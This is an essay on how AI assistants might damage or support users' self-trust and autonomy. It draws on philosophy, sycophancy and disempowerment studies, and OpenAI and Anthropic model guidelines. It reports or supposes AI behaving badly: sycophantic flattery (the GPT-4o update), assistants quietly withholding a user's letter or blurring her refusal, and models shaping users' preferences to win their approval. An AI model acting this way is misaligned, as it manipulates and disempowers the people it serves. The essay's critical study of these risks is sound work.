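For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their confidence in AI and in themselves, and collected 936 examples of work they had done with AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

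This fits Govier's view that people can't carry reflection through unless they rely on their own judgement. But it is weak evidence, because the workers assessed their own thinking and a third factor might explain the association. Someone who knows a subject well will tend to be more confident and find more to question in the AI's answer.

The survey doesn't show that using AI lowered anyone's confidence either. It measured people's confidence in their ability to do particular tasks, and a woman may doubt that she can write a good market report without doubting that she should decide who writes it. Lee and colleagues also found that critical thinking shifted towards checking information and fitting the AI's answers into the work. A person who does this carefully may have as much control over the result as one who wrote every word.

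The nearest parallel to the physician's wife would be a user who becomes convinced that she is mistaken when she isn't. Suppose Vera correctly remembers her doctor halving her dose of a medicine, and the assistant replies that no doctor would do that. If its earlier answers were good, she has some reason to doubt her memory, as the wife had some reason to believe her husband. Vera might quickly regain trust in her memory by ringing the surgery. Recovering would be harder if the assistant had wrongly convinced her that she overreacted at dinner, because she would have nobody to ring who could settle the question.

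None of these studies was designed to count such cases. Cheng and colleagues were looking for too much agreement. Sharma and colleagues would presumably have classed a wrong correction as invented information, which they found much less often than flattery.

None of these studies measured self-worth in Benson's sense or self-trust in McLeod's. Sharma and colleagues use the word "self-worth" both for one of the less common subjects on which users wanted Claude's verdict and to describe users whose attachment to Claude is mild, but they seem to mean it roughly in the everyday sense. A researcher could test Benson's idea by asking people, before and after several months of using an assistant, whether they think themselves fit to make a certain decision and to answer for it. Testing McLeod's idea would also require asking whether they expect to stand by their values.

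### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) sets out how the company intends its models to behave. It describes the assistant as a tool and commits OpenAI to maximising "users' autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool", as far as this is safe and feasible. Autonomy here seems to mean freedom to get what one wants from the product. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for "undermining human autonomy", but doesn't define autonomy there either.

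Instructions to the model have different ranks. Neither users nor developers can override the highest, called root rules. Users can override the lowest, called guidelines, without saying so. For example, if someone asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies. OpenAI prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines, to avoid being paternalistic.

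But OpenAI made one instruction about reliance a root rule. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user thinks of it as a companion. So a lonely man who has thought carefully about it and would like to depend on ChatGPT can't switch the rule off. OpenAI may have good reasons for the rule, but it limits what people can get from the product, whatever they prefer.

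The same update expanded the guidance on users who show signs of delusion or mania. The model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing unfounded beliefs. A December 2025 update added principles for teenagers, including that AI can't replace real-world care.

In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes could help users judge how far to trust what they read. But a model that corrects false premises may sometimes correct true ones. For example, if a user mentions something that happened last week, a model trained months earlier might treat it as a mistake.

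The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes OpenAI as wanting models to behave like "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

These instructions mostly concern what users may do with the product, what they believe and whom they depend on. None is about a person's sense that she is fit to make her own decisions, though some will affect how users regard themselves. Honest criticism may lower a writer's opinion of her novel, and the guidance on delusions would presumably cover a man who thinks he is a prophet. In a conversation with the physician's wife, a model could follow all the instructions by being honest, avoiding flattery and taking care not to encourage dependence, and she might still leave the decision to her husband.

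Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar role in Claude's training, but it reflects a different idea of what a model should be. The company hopes to help models "embody the best in humanity". Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* presents the document as a vision of Claude's values and of the kind of entity the company would like Claude to be. Anthropic explains its reasons at length because it thinks this is more likely to cultivate good values during training.

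OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) is more cautious. The company's own goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow the ranked instructions even when some people might disagree with the result, and one reason it gives is that it values human autonomy.

Both approaches have difficulty with a user who asks to be told what to do. Suppose Vera asks every morning what to wear, what to eat and whom to ring. A model that only follows instructions will answer, and she may gradually decide less for herself. A model with values of its own might encourage her to choose, but it would then be acting on some view of what is good for her. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering her, "however well-intentioned" it is.

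### Whether the instructions work

Anthropic says that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution, and OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the *Model Spec* prohibited this. OpenAI withdrew the update. It later admitted that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" and that this hadn't been a primary focus (quoted in Willison, 2025).

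*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how far assistants support human agency across six kinds of behaviour. Language models wrote the users' messages and graded the assistants' replies. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on avoiding the manipulation of users' values, so a single score for how well an assistant respects autonomy could be misleading. The test covers only what assistants write, so it can't show how a real person would have felt about herself afterwards.

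Such results go out of date quickly. For instance, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. But *HumanAgencyBench* found no consistent sign that greater capability leads to better support for agency, so newer models won't necessarily do better.

A more lasting difficulty is that people often like the behaviour these instructions are meant to prevent. In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

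Sharma and colleagues found much the same in conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Ratings were more often positive than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They were also more often positive when users had clearly adopted false beliefs, presumably because the users didn't know the beliefs were false. They were much less often positive than average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret.

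In this set of rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles. Fewer people may also have bothered to rate conversations about ordinary mistakes as the models improved.

Training models to please users may undo some of what companies write in their instructions. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude then produced 32 replies to each, and the researchers checked which ones the preference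 model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring replies changed the rate of disempowering ones little. The preference model was therefore less biased towards such replies than users' own ratings might suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

The test used another language model to classify replies as disempowering, and its classifications were sometimes inconsistent. In some cases two replies gave identical advice, and the model classified only the one without a phrase such as "but you know best" as disempowering. That phrase might remind a confident user that the decision is hers, but the physician's wife would probably have taken it for politeness.

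## Could an AI respect these conditions without judging what users want?

Doctors face a version of this problem. They know more than their patients and usually mean well, and a patient who doubts herself may hear a suggestion as an order. In the sixth chapter of her thesis, McLeod explains how obstetricians could protect their patients' self-trust. She drew partly on about six months of observing appointments at prenatal, ultrasound and infertility clinics.

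### McLeod's advice to obstetricians

Lara is thirty-seven and pregnant for the first time, after years of hoping for a child. The risk of Down's syndrome at her age is 1 in 227. Amniocentesis would give her a diagnosis but has a 0.5% chance of ending the pregnancy, while a blood test would only give her a better estimate of her own risk. She would be the child's sole carer and has to keep working. She expects some people to call her irresponsible if she refuses the tests, and others to think her heartless if she has a late abortion. She badly wants to make the right decision but doesn't trust herself to do so.

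McLeod thinks Lara's obstetrician should support refusing the tests as fully as having them. Lara needs time and needs to hear from social workers, genetic counsellors and perhaps the parents of disabled children about what each choice would mean for her life. The obstetrician should keep her opinion to herself as far as she can, because it would carry so much weight. McLeod cites a study in which 75% of women believed they couldn't refuse prenatal diagnosis once someone had offered it.

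Even this advice depends on a judgement about the options. McLeod says a doctor would probably be wrong to be equally supportive whether a woman takes or refuses a drug that greatly reduces her risk of passing HIV to her fetus. Lara's case is different because, in McLeod's view, women have no moral duty to accept or refuse prenatal tests. So although the obstetrician doesn't judge what Lara wants, she has already decided that either choice would be reasonable.

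Lara might still distrust herself after this help and ask the obstetrician to decide. McLeod says that deciding for her probably wouldn't violate her autonomy, since someone who distrusts herself that deeply has no autonomy to exercise. But the obstetrician knows less than Lara about Lara's values and circumstances, and so has no good reason to think she would choose better. McLeod adds that even a doctor who did know best should use that knowledge to help the patient trust herself, so the self-trust condition is not "a potential avenue for paternalistic intervention".

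This protects Lara less securely than it seems to. The point about ignorance applies to a doctor who sees her briefly once a month, but an assistant that had read ten years of her messages might know her values quite well. The only reason left not to take over would then be the duty to build up her self-trust. It would be safer to give Lara a right to decide that doesn't depend on how autonomous she is, as Narayan's standard does for any normal adult who hasn't been coerced.

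McLeod's second patient, Melissa, is twenty-five and left school after grade nine. She often has concerns about her care, but when her obstetrician asks if she has any, she shakes her head. She trusts her own judgement but not her ability to speak to him without confirming the stereotype that uneducated people are stupid. When he offers her a prenatal test she would rather not have, she accepts because she assumes he wouldn't offer it unless he thought she should have it.

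So her doctor should not take silence for agreement. He could tell her that he doesn't expect her to have the test and would support her if she refused. But McLeod warns that this might sound as if he thinks she is too stupid to understand the choice. The psychologist Claude Steele, whose research on such stereotypes McLeod uses, suggests being optimistic about a person's abilities and giving her difficult decisions to make.

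McLeod also wants clinicians to respect what a woman knows about her own body. One pregnant woman was sure she had felt her baby move while riding the Metro. Her sonographer told her it was a few weeks too early to feel movement, and she concluded that she must have been wrong. McLeod accepts that doctors sometimes have to correct patients, but they can discuss what the woman felt before telling her what it was. If they routinely dismiss such perceptions, she may stop trusting what she feels.

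Some patients trust themselves too much. McLeod imagines a pregnant smoker who says she will cut down without treatment, although she has often promised to quit and never has. McLeod recommends the philosopher Martin Benjamin's method of "integrity-preserving" persuasion. The doctor reminds the woman of her earlier attempts, assumes that she cares about her own health and her baby's, and argues from those values that she should choose the method most likely to work. The doctor might be mistaken about her values, especially if she is depressed. Doctors also often can't tell whether a patient trusts herself too much. If a woman continues her pregnancy knowing that the child will have a genetic disorder, for example, usually only she and the people close to her can judge whether she will cope.

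### Avoiding damage, building confidence and discounting requests

McLeod doesn't discuss machines, but a company could apply her ideas to an AI assistant in at least three ways. The assistant could avoid damaging users' self-trust, try to build it, or give less weight to requests from users who seem to lack it. These policies require very different judgements.

To avoid doing damage, the assistant has to know which remarks are likely to do it. In *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, Kirk-Giannini (2025) argues that a man gaslights a woman when he presents her with a "strong challenge", a claim whose truth would be good evidence that she lacks competence in some area. She must give his word significant weight, and he must not know that the claim is true or that she lacks the competence. He doesn't need to intend any harm. Telling someone who is looking at a yellow vase in good light that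 it is blue is a strong challenge, because people with working eyes don't make that mistake. Telling a palaeontologist that her theory about the dinosaurs is implausible is not, since competent palaeontologists often get such things wrong.

Kirk-Giannini used to count only attacks on basic competences as gaslighting. He changed his mind because of an example from the philosopher Scott Hill, in which colleagues dismiss a woman's evidence of discrimination by telling her that women can't do advanced statistics. Their remark is also a strong challenge, although advanced statistics is hardly a basic skill. If her colleagues had said only that her calculation must contain an error somewhere, they would not have been gaslighting her.

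The distinction gives an assistant a fairly practical rule. If Vera says that her doctor halved her dose and the assistant replies that no doctor would do that, it implies that she can't remember a recent conversation. It could say instead that the dose is unusually low and that she should check the label or ring the surgery. To choose the better reply, the assistant needs to know something about medicine and how good its evidence is, but it doesn't need an opinion about what Vera wants from life. Sometimes it will have to challenge a user's competence, for instance if a man with dementia insists that he has already taken tablets that are still in the box.

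Building a user's self-trust can require knowing more about them. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* compares two people using Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. A nine-year-old has minimal autonomy when she uses it, while a professional editor retains a high degree of it. An assistant meant to strengthen people's abilities therefore needs to know how able they already are.

But some support doesn't depend on this. An assistant can give anyone time and information and welcome either choice equally, as Lara's obstetrician should. Sharma and colleagues list both "This is ultimately your decision to make" and "you know your situation best" as replies that preserve a user's authority, but these are different claims. The first is about the right to decide, which nearly every adult has, however badly she chooses. The second is about what she knows, and it may be false. An assistant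 can affirm a user's right to decide, which is close to what Benson cares about, without guessing whether she deserves the optimism about her competence that McLeod requires.

Giving less weight to a self-doubting user's request is the most dangerous of the three policies. The assistant would have to judge her attitude to herself and then treat it as a defect in her authority. This repeats the physician's mistake, and it might be worse if the assistant didn't tell her, since the physician's wife at least knew what her husband thought of her. For example, an assistant managing her email might quietly hold back a letter for a day, or make her refusal so vague that her employer thinks she is still interested.

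The best argument for this policy concerns people who want to do something drastic because they feel worthless. A woman might ask the assistant to transfer all her savings to her brother because she thinks he deserves them more. Doing so at once would seem callous, but the assistant could pause and ask every user to confirm before it makes a large, irreversible transfer. That gives her a chance to reconsider without implying that her word counts for less than other people's. Some confident users will find the delay annoying, which seems acceptable.

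### Three people decline a promotion

Suppose a manager offers Sofia, Bridget and Leila each a post as a team leader, and each asks an AI assistant to help her turn it down. Sofia writes that she has thought about it for two weeks and would rather have her evenings with her children. Bridget writes that she is no good at deciding things, so she had better stay where she is. Leila writes that a bigger firm is sure to offer her something better by spring, though she mentioned earlier in the conversation that she had applied to two such firms this year and neither had interviewed her.

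The assistant could assess these requests by what each woman wants, by how she reached her decision, or by how she regards herself.

| | Content test | Procedural test | Self-attitude test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia | Help, unless her reason rests on a false norm | Help | Help |
| Bridget | Help | Find out whether she has considered the offer | Help, and make clear that the decision is hers |
| Leila | Help | Help, and perhaps correct her forecast | For Benson, help; for McLeod, question her confidence if it is unjustified |

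All three women want the same thing, so a content test applied only to the preference must give the same result for all three. Stoljar's kind of test also covers the norm behind the preference. If Sofia thinks that mothers should be at home in the evening, the assistant would have to decide whether that norm is false and demeaning. It might end up questioning the woman who has thought hardest about her choice and simply obeying the one who believes she can't think.

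On a procedural test, much depends on facts the assistant doesn't have. Bridget may have considered the offer for a month before concluding that she can't decide. Leila has reflected, but using bad information, as the man with the umbrella did, so Allen would presumably say her choice is free. He could still agree that somebody should give her accurate information.

The self-attitude test singles out Bridget, which seems right. Whether it also singles out Leila depends on what she is wrong about. If she overrates her own ability, McLeod might call her self-trust unjustified. If she doesn't know that big firms have stopped hiring, she is wrong about the job market, and we don't need a theory about how she relates to herself to explain her mistake.

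A suitable reply to Sofia is the email she asked for and nothing else:

> Dear Martin, Thank you for offering me the team leader's post. I've thought about it carefully and have decided to stay in my present job. I'm grateful that you considered me, and I look forward to working with whoever takes it on.

Bridget should get an email too, since the assistant shouldn't make its help depend on her accepting advice:

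> Here's a draft: "Dear Martin, Thank you for offering me the team leader's post. I've decided to stay in my present job, but I'm grateful that you thought of me." You can send it now or take some time first. If you'd like to compare the two jobs, I can make a list from what you tell me you'd enjoy and dislike about each. It's your decision, and I can just as easily help you write a yes.

Here the assistant treats her as the person who will decide, and offers her some of what McLeod wants for Lara. It doesn't tell her that she is good at making decisions, because it doesn't know whether she is, and it doesn't ask why she thinks so little of herself.

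Leila needs to hear about a risk:

> Here's a draft: "Dear Martin, Thank you for offering me the team leader's post, but I've decided not to take it." Neither of the two firms you applied to this year interviewed you, so a better offer by spring may be less likely than you expect. If you'd turn this job down anyway, the note is ready to send. Otherwise, you could ask Martin for another week and find out who is hiring.

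The reply follows Benjamin's method, since it relies on what Leila has said and on her own wish for a better job. It also fits *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning models with a written specification. The specification says that when a request has risks the user may have overlooked, the model should "make those risks clear and then respect their choice", and that it should treat users as adults capable of determining what is good for them. That works well for Leila, but Bridget denies that she is capable of this. If she asks the assistant to decide for her, it can respect that choice only by making the next one for her.

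### Inferring an attitude from a request

The assistant's only evidence that Bridget distrusts herself is one sentence. People say casually that they are hopeless at decisions, and she might be joking or want a polite excuse. Melissa could also mislead the assistant, because she looks passive but thinks her own concerns are sensible.

A friend could compare what Bridget writes with how she behaves. In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, Leuenberger writes that an AI companion has access only to what the user chooses to share, and can't observe the user's actions or talk to anyone else about them. Leuenberger concludes that companions are poorly suited to correcting self-deception. For the same reason, they are probably poor at recognising self-distrust.

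The request itself can also mislead an assistant. If people who distrust themselves turn down promotions more often, a well-trained assistant might learn to treat turning one down as a sign of self-distrust, and question people who do it more than people who accept. Benson's condition lets an autonomous person want any job, but an assistant that estimates self-worth from what people want will treat some wants with suspicion. So a condition that is neutral about content in theory can stop being neutral when an outsider tries to apply it. Neither Benson nor McLeod makes this argument, but it is a strong reason for an assistant not to sort its users by how they seem to regard themselves.

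Developers could check for the problem by reversing the request. If Bridget had written that she was no good at deciding things and so had better accept the promotion, the assistant should offer her the same time, list and reminder that the decision is hers. If it offers these only when she declines, it is judging her ambitions. This check would show whether users' preferences affect how the assistant reads their attitudes, but not whether it reads them correctly.

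Even a correct inference can be unwelcome. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents a system that infers people's motivations from their interactions and warns that users may dislike being "perceived" by an AI, particularly when the insight is critical of them. It also notes that AI systems often sound authoritative, which hides the subjective judgements behind their outputs. If the assistant told Bridget that her messages indicated low self-worth, she might believe it because it sounded like a test result.

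Storing the conclusion would be worse. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), on how language models respond to vulnerable users, treats vulnerability as emerging in a situation rather than as a stable trait. Bridget may doubt herself about jobs on a Sunday night but run the school fair with complete confidence. An assistant that remembered her as someone who lacks confidence might still treat her that way years after the doubt had passed.

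### Asking and reassuring

The assistant could ask instead of guessing. But if it asks Sofia whether she might be underestimating herself, she may wonder whether her reasons sounded like excuses. Bridget may take the same question as confirmation that something is wrong with her thinking. An assistant might also ask it whenever a user turns something down, whereas a friend might ask only once.

It is usually safer to ask about the decision than about the person making it. Asking Bridget "When does Martin need an answer?" might slow her down as effectively as asking about her self-esteem, without suggesting that she has a problem. Kirk-Giannini's *Dilemmatic Gaslighting* advises people who challenge someone's interpretation of her own life to ask themselves whether they are in a position to know better. An assistant rarely knows better than Bridget what she would enjoy doing all day.

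But a rule against personal questions would exclude some helpful ones. Suppose Bridget mentions that her boyfriend often tells her she is bad at making decisions. A good friend would ask what he says and whether she thinks it is true, and those questions might help her a great deal. An assistant could reasonably ask them too, because she raised the subject herself.

Reassurance has a different danger. If the assistant tells Bridget that she has excellent judgement, it is flattering her without evidence, like the teachers who praised Rosa along with everybody else. She may also keep returning for more reassurance. Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, list "reassurance dependence", overprotection and manipulative care among the failures of supportive AI. Their method generates several candidate replies and chooses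 among them using a score that rewards helpfulness and support for autonomy, and penalises coercion and encouraging dependency.

On their own benchmark, the chosen replies scored 0.25 higher than those of a model trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and 0.07 higher than those of models trained on preferences. This is expected, because the replies were chosen for high scores, and it doesn't show that anybody became less dependent. Counting dependency and overprotection as separate failures is useful, because a developer who tries to reduce one can easily increase the other.

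Steele's advice to give people difficult decisions suggests a better kind of encouragement. If Bridget makes her list and notices that the extra pay wouldn't cover the extra childcare, the assistant can truthfully tell her that she has found something important. Her own work is then evidence that she can think about the problem. But if she reasons badly, an honest assistant can't give her this evidence and may have to point out a mistake. McLeod could accept that, because she wants self-trust to be justified.

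Leuenberger recognises that an agreeable companion can give people a more confident picture of themselves but can also encourage self-delusion. One of her suggestions is to let people adjust how agreeable their companion is. This would leave the choice with users, but someone who badly wants reassurance might choose the setting that is worst for them.

### The authority of a sincere assistant

If an assistant avoided all these mistakes and gave such good advice that users came to trust it deeply, it would have much the same authority over them as the physician in Benson's example had over his wife.

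McLeod gives some evidence that people do defer to technology in this way. The anthropologists Carole Browner and Nancy Press found that pregnant American women often questioned medical advice that conflicted with their own experience of their bodies, but were unlikely to reject it if a technology such as ultrasound supported it. McLeod suggests another explanation for this. A woman can ignore advice about her diet at home, but she can't secretly refuse a scan. If McLeod is right, users are safer with an assistant that only gives advice, because they can ignore the advice in private. An assistant that sends emails and makes appointments for them takes away some of that protection.

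Philosophers would disagree about whether a sincere assistant could gaslight anyone. On Kirk-Giannini's account, the only intention gaslighting requires is the intention to communicate the claim, so a mistaken assistant might gaslight someone if it can intend to communicate at all. Bagnoli describes isolating a victim from the wider community as an effective strategy of gaslighting. If gaslighting is a strategy for gaining power over someone, an assistant that makes an honest mistake isn't gaslighting, however much harm it causes.

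Bagnoli also thinks that bystanders can help the victim recover her standing. An assistant could sometimes do this. The junior academic whose colleagues told her not to be so sensitive might learn from it that people are entitled to report a slap. But an assistant could make other bystanders less useful. If a woman's husband, friend and doctor had all consulted the same assistant, she might hear its mistake from all three and think that they had confirmed it independently.

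Kempt, Colombo and Nagel argue that "we should not automate relational autonomy". Mackenzie's account of recognition suggests one reason to agree. If people can see themselves as having authority over their lives only when others treat them as having it, Bridget may need recognition from someone who could have withheld it. An assistant that tells every user the decision is hers has not recognised anything about Bridget.

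The objection is persuasive for people who have good friends. Others may have nobody to talk to, or may find it easier to discuss something embarrassing with a machine that doesn't judge them. Leuenberger counts this as an advantage of AI companions. Someone who practises explaining her decision to an assistant may also be readier to explain it to her manager. And a company could agree that machines shouldn't try to build people's self-trust but still require its assistant not to damage it.

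### What a self-doubting user's approval is worth

Suppose a company builds an assistant to do whatever its users endorse. Bridget lets it choose her job, her flat and how she spends her weekends. Every month the company asks whether she is happy with this, and she replies that the assistant decides much better than she ever could. The physician's wife would have said something similar about her husband. Both women approve of the arrangement because they distrust themselves, and that self-distrust is also what makes the arrangement worrying.

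*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people respond to manipulative behaviour by chatbots, found a milder form of this problem. A few participants didn't challenge the behaviour because they doubted their own judgement or trusted the AI too much. One, shown an example of excessive flattery, admitted they would immediately believe an AI that told them they were in the top 1–2%. These participants mostly seem to have doubted their understanding of AI, not their fitness to run their own lives. Still, their silence did not show that they had considered the behaviour and found it acceptable.

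Confident users can also be unreliable judges. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* describes "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep an illusion of competence while becoming dependent on a system. Such a person might praise the assistant for helping her think for herself.

If the company responds by ignoring what Bridget says, it gives her word less weight because she lacks self-trust, which is the policy that resembles the physician's. It can avoid this by separating two uses of her approval. When Bridget tells the assistant to send the email, she gives it permission, and her permission should count for as much as Sofia's. When the company takes her monthly answer to show that the assistant is good for her, it uses her approval as evidence. It can treat that evidence as weak without disrespecting her, just as a surgeon can respect a patient's consent without taking her thanks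 as proof that the operation worked.

The company could get better evidence by asking whether Bridget sometimes rejects the assistant's suggestions, whether she makes some decisions without it, and what she thinks of the arrangement after a month on her own. The company should probably pay more attention to her complaints than to her praise, since someone who distrusts her own judgement has to overcome that distrust to complain.

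None of this evidence is neutral by itself. Tomas wants his brother to run his life because he finds decisions tedious, and he might be just as glad to hand them to a machine. If the company counted every decision he delegated as a failure, it would be judging what he wants. To tell Tomas from Bridget, the company would need to know why each delegates. Researchers could survey volunteers about their reasons and use the answers to improve the assistant for everyone, which would be safer than having the assistant guess each user's reasons and treat her accordingly.

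The company might instead try to work out what Bridget would endorse if she trusted herself. This resembles Allen's amended test and raises the same problem of which facts and attitudes to supply. Bridget might become confident because a friend encouraged her to be ambitious, or because her church taught her that quiet work is valuable. The two confident Bridgets might want different jobs, and the company would have to choose which Bridget to follow.

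The assistant might also shape Bridget into someone who approves of it. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) warns that the models behind AI assistants can analyse users' preferences and potentially tinker with them to achieve an objective. If the objective is approval, the assistant could achieve it by making Bridget confident and grateful, and her approval would be sincere. To find out whether the assistant had done her any good, the company would have to rely partly on standards it had set before she started using the assistant, and on the judgement of people who don't depend on the assistant.
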